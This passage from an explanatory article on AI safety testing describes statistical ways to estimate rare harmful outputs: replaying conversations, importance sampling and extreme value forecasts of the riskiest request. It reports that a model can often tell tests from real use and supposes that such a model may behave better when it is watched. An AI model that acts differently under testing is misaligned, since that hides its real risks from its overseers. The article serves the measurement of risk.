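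Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the live one, including in how they sampled, rather than from changes in what users asked. If the test system had matched the live one exactly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Overall, the method was not clearly better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more useful for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, where its error was smaller in 8 of 11 cases. Nobody can know in advance which rates will stay the same, so a forecast that catches large changes still has value.

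Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, a traditional test would underestimate how often it does harm, and drawing more samples would not correct that.

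### Estimating harms too rare to sample

Sampling a model directly becomes too expensive when harm is very rare. To estimate a rate of 1 in a million to within about 10%, a tester would need roughly 100 million answers. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that does harm much more often, then correct for the alteration:

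estimated chance of harm = (1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

The sum runs over k answers from the altered model. For each answer x_i, h is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 draws, and the altered model gives it half the time. In 500 draws from the altered model, the answer appears about 250 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate for the original model is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, which is 1 in 10,000. In 500 draws from the original model, the answer would have only a 5% chance of appearing.

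In this ideal case, 500 draws are as informative as about 5 million direct ones. In practice, the method reduced the number of draws needed by a factor of 10 to 20. A model can word a harmful answer in many ways, and the total may depend heavily on a few answers that the original model is much more likely to produce than the altered one. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the two models similar, for instance by blending their token probabilities, and use a tenth of the requests to choose the blend that should give the most precise estimates.

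They checked the results against direct estimates from 10,000 draws, and most agreed closely. But direct estimates are rough for rare harms. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the estimated rate is 1 in 1,000, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. The comparison also left out requests for which 10,000 draws produced no harm. Some of the published estimates are far too low for anyone to check, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

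The method has other limits:

- It needs the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.
- It inherits the judge's errors.
- If the altered model rarely produces some kind of harm that the original can produce, most runs will miss it and give too low an estimate.
- The tests covered single replies by models that don't reason before answering.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate the probability of even rarer harms, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, if one case in ten reaches a first danger level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on for six levels, the event's probability is one in a million. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates. Ordinary measures of error help little here, because an estimate of 1 in 1,000 for a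 true rate of 1 in a million is off by only 0.1 percentage points, even though it is 1,000 times too high.

A precise estimate for one request may be a poor guide to the next. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated chance of harm from about 1 in a million to 19%. A tester therefore needs to know the chance of harm from the riskiest request users may send.

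### Forecasting the riskiest request

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a small set of requests. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample:

1. Collect test requests similar to those that users will send.
2. Estimate the chance p of a harmful answer to each.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
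4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how many requests it takes, on average, to find one that high.
5. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the logarithm of p by the same proportion. Here is an example in which a tester has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others:

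| Number of requests | Chance of harm for the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |

The riskiest request the tester has seen has a 0.01% chance of producing harm, so it would probably pass a hundred tests. But according to the forecast, 100,000 requests will probably include one that produces harm about once in 60 attempts.

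Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and two base models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test set sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. In a safety test, underestimating risk is usually the worse mistake, and the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

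In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. This misses harmful answers that take other forms. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked for a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, but the range of risks was also narrower because they left out substances for which a request's risk had already passed 50%.

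Estimating p from a limited number of answers can also exaggerate the forecast, through the same winner's curse that affects best-of-n. Suppose that 1,000 requests all have a 1% chance of harm and a tester draws 100 answers to each. The highest measured rate will be about 5%, by luck. Since the forecast relies on the ten highest values, the tester should draw fresh answers to those ten requests before fitting the line. Importance sampling could reduce the noise with less computation, and Angell and colleagues combined it with the forecast. Using 30% of their reworded requests, they predicted the worst risks among the other 70% fairly accurately. This test was easier than forecasting for a real release, because rewordings of the same question could fall in both groups.

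Small risks add up over many requests, even if no single request looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, by combining the measured chances of harm for ordinary requests with the forecast chances for the riskiest ones.

All these forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of requests as the tester did. That assumption fails when people adapt their requests to the model's answers or use the model in new ways. The forecasts also cover at most about a thousand times as many requests as the test set, whereas popular chatbots handle billions.

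OpenAI's replayed conversations make the requests more realistic, but a simulation can still be too small to catch rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky kinds of conversation more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference, which applies importance sampling to the requests instead of the answers. This still can't reveal a failure that only a new ability makes possible if no user of the old model made a request that would trigger it.
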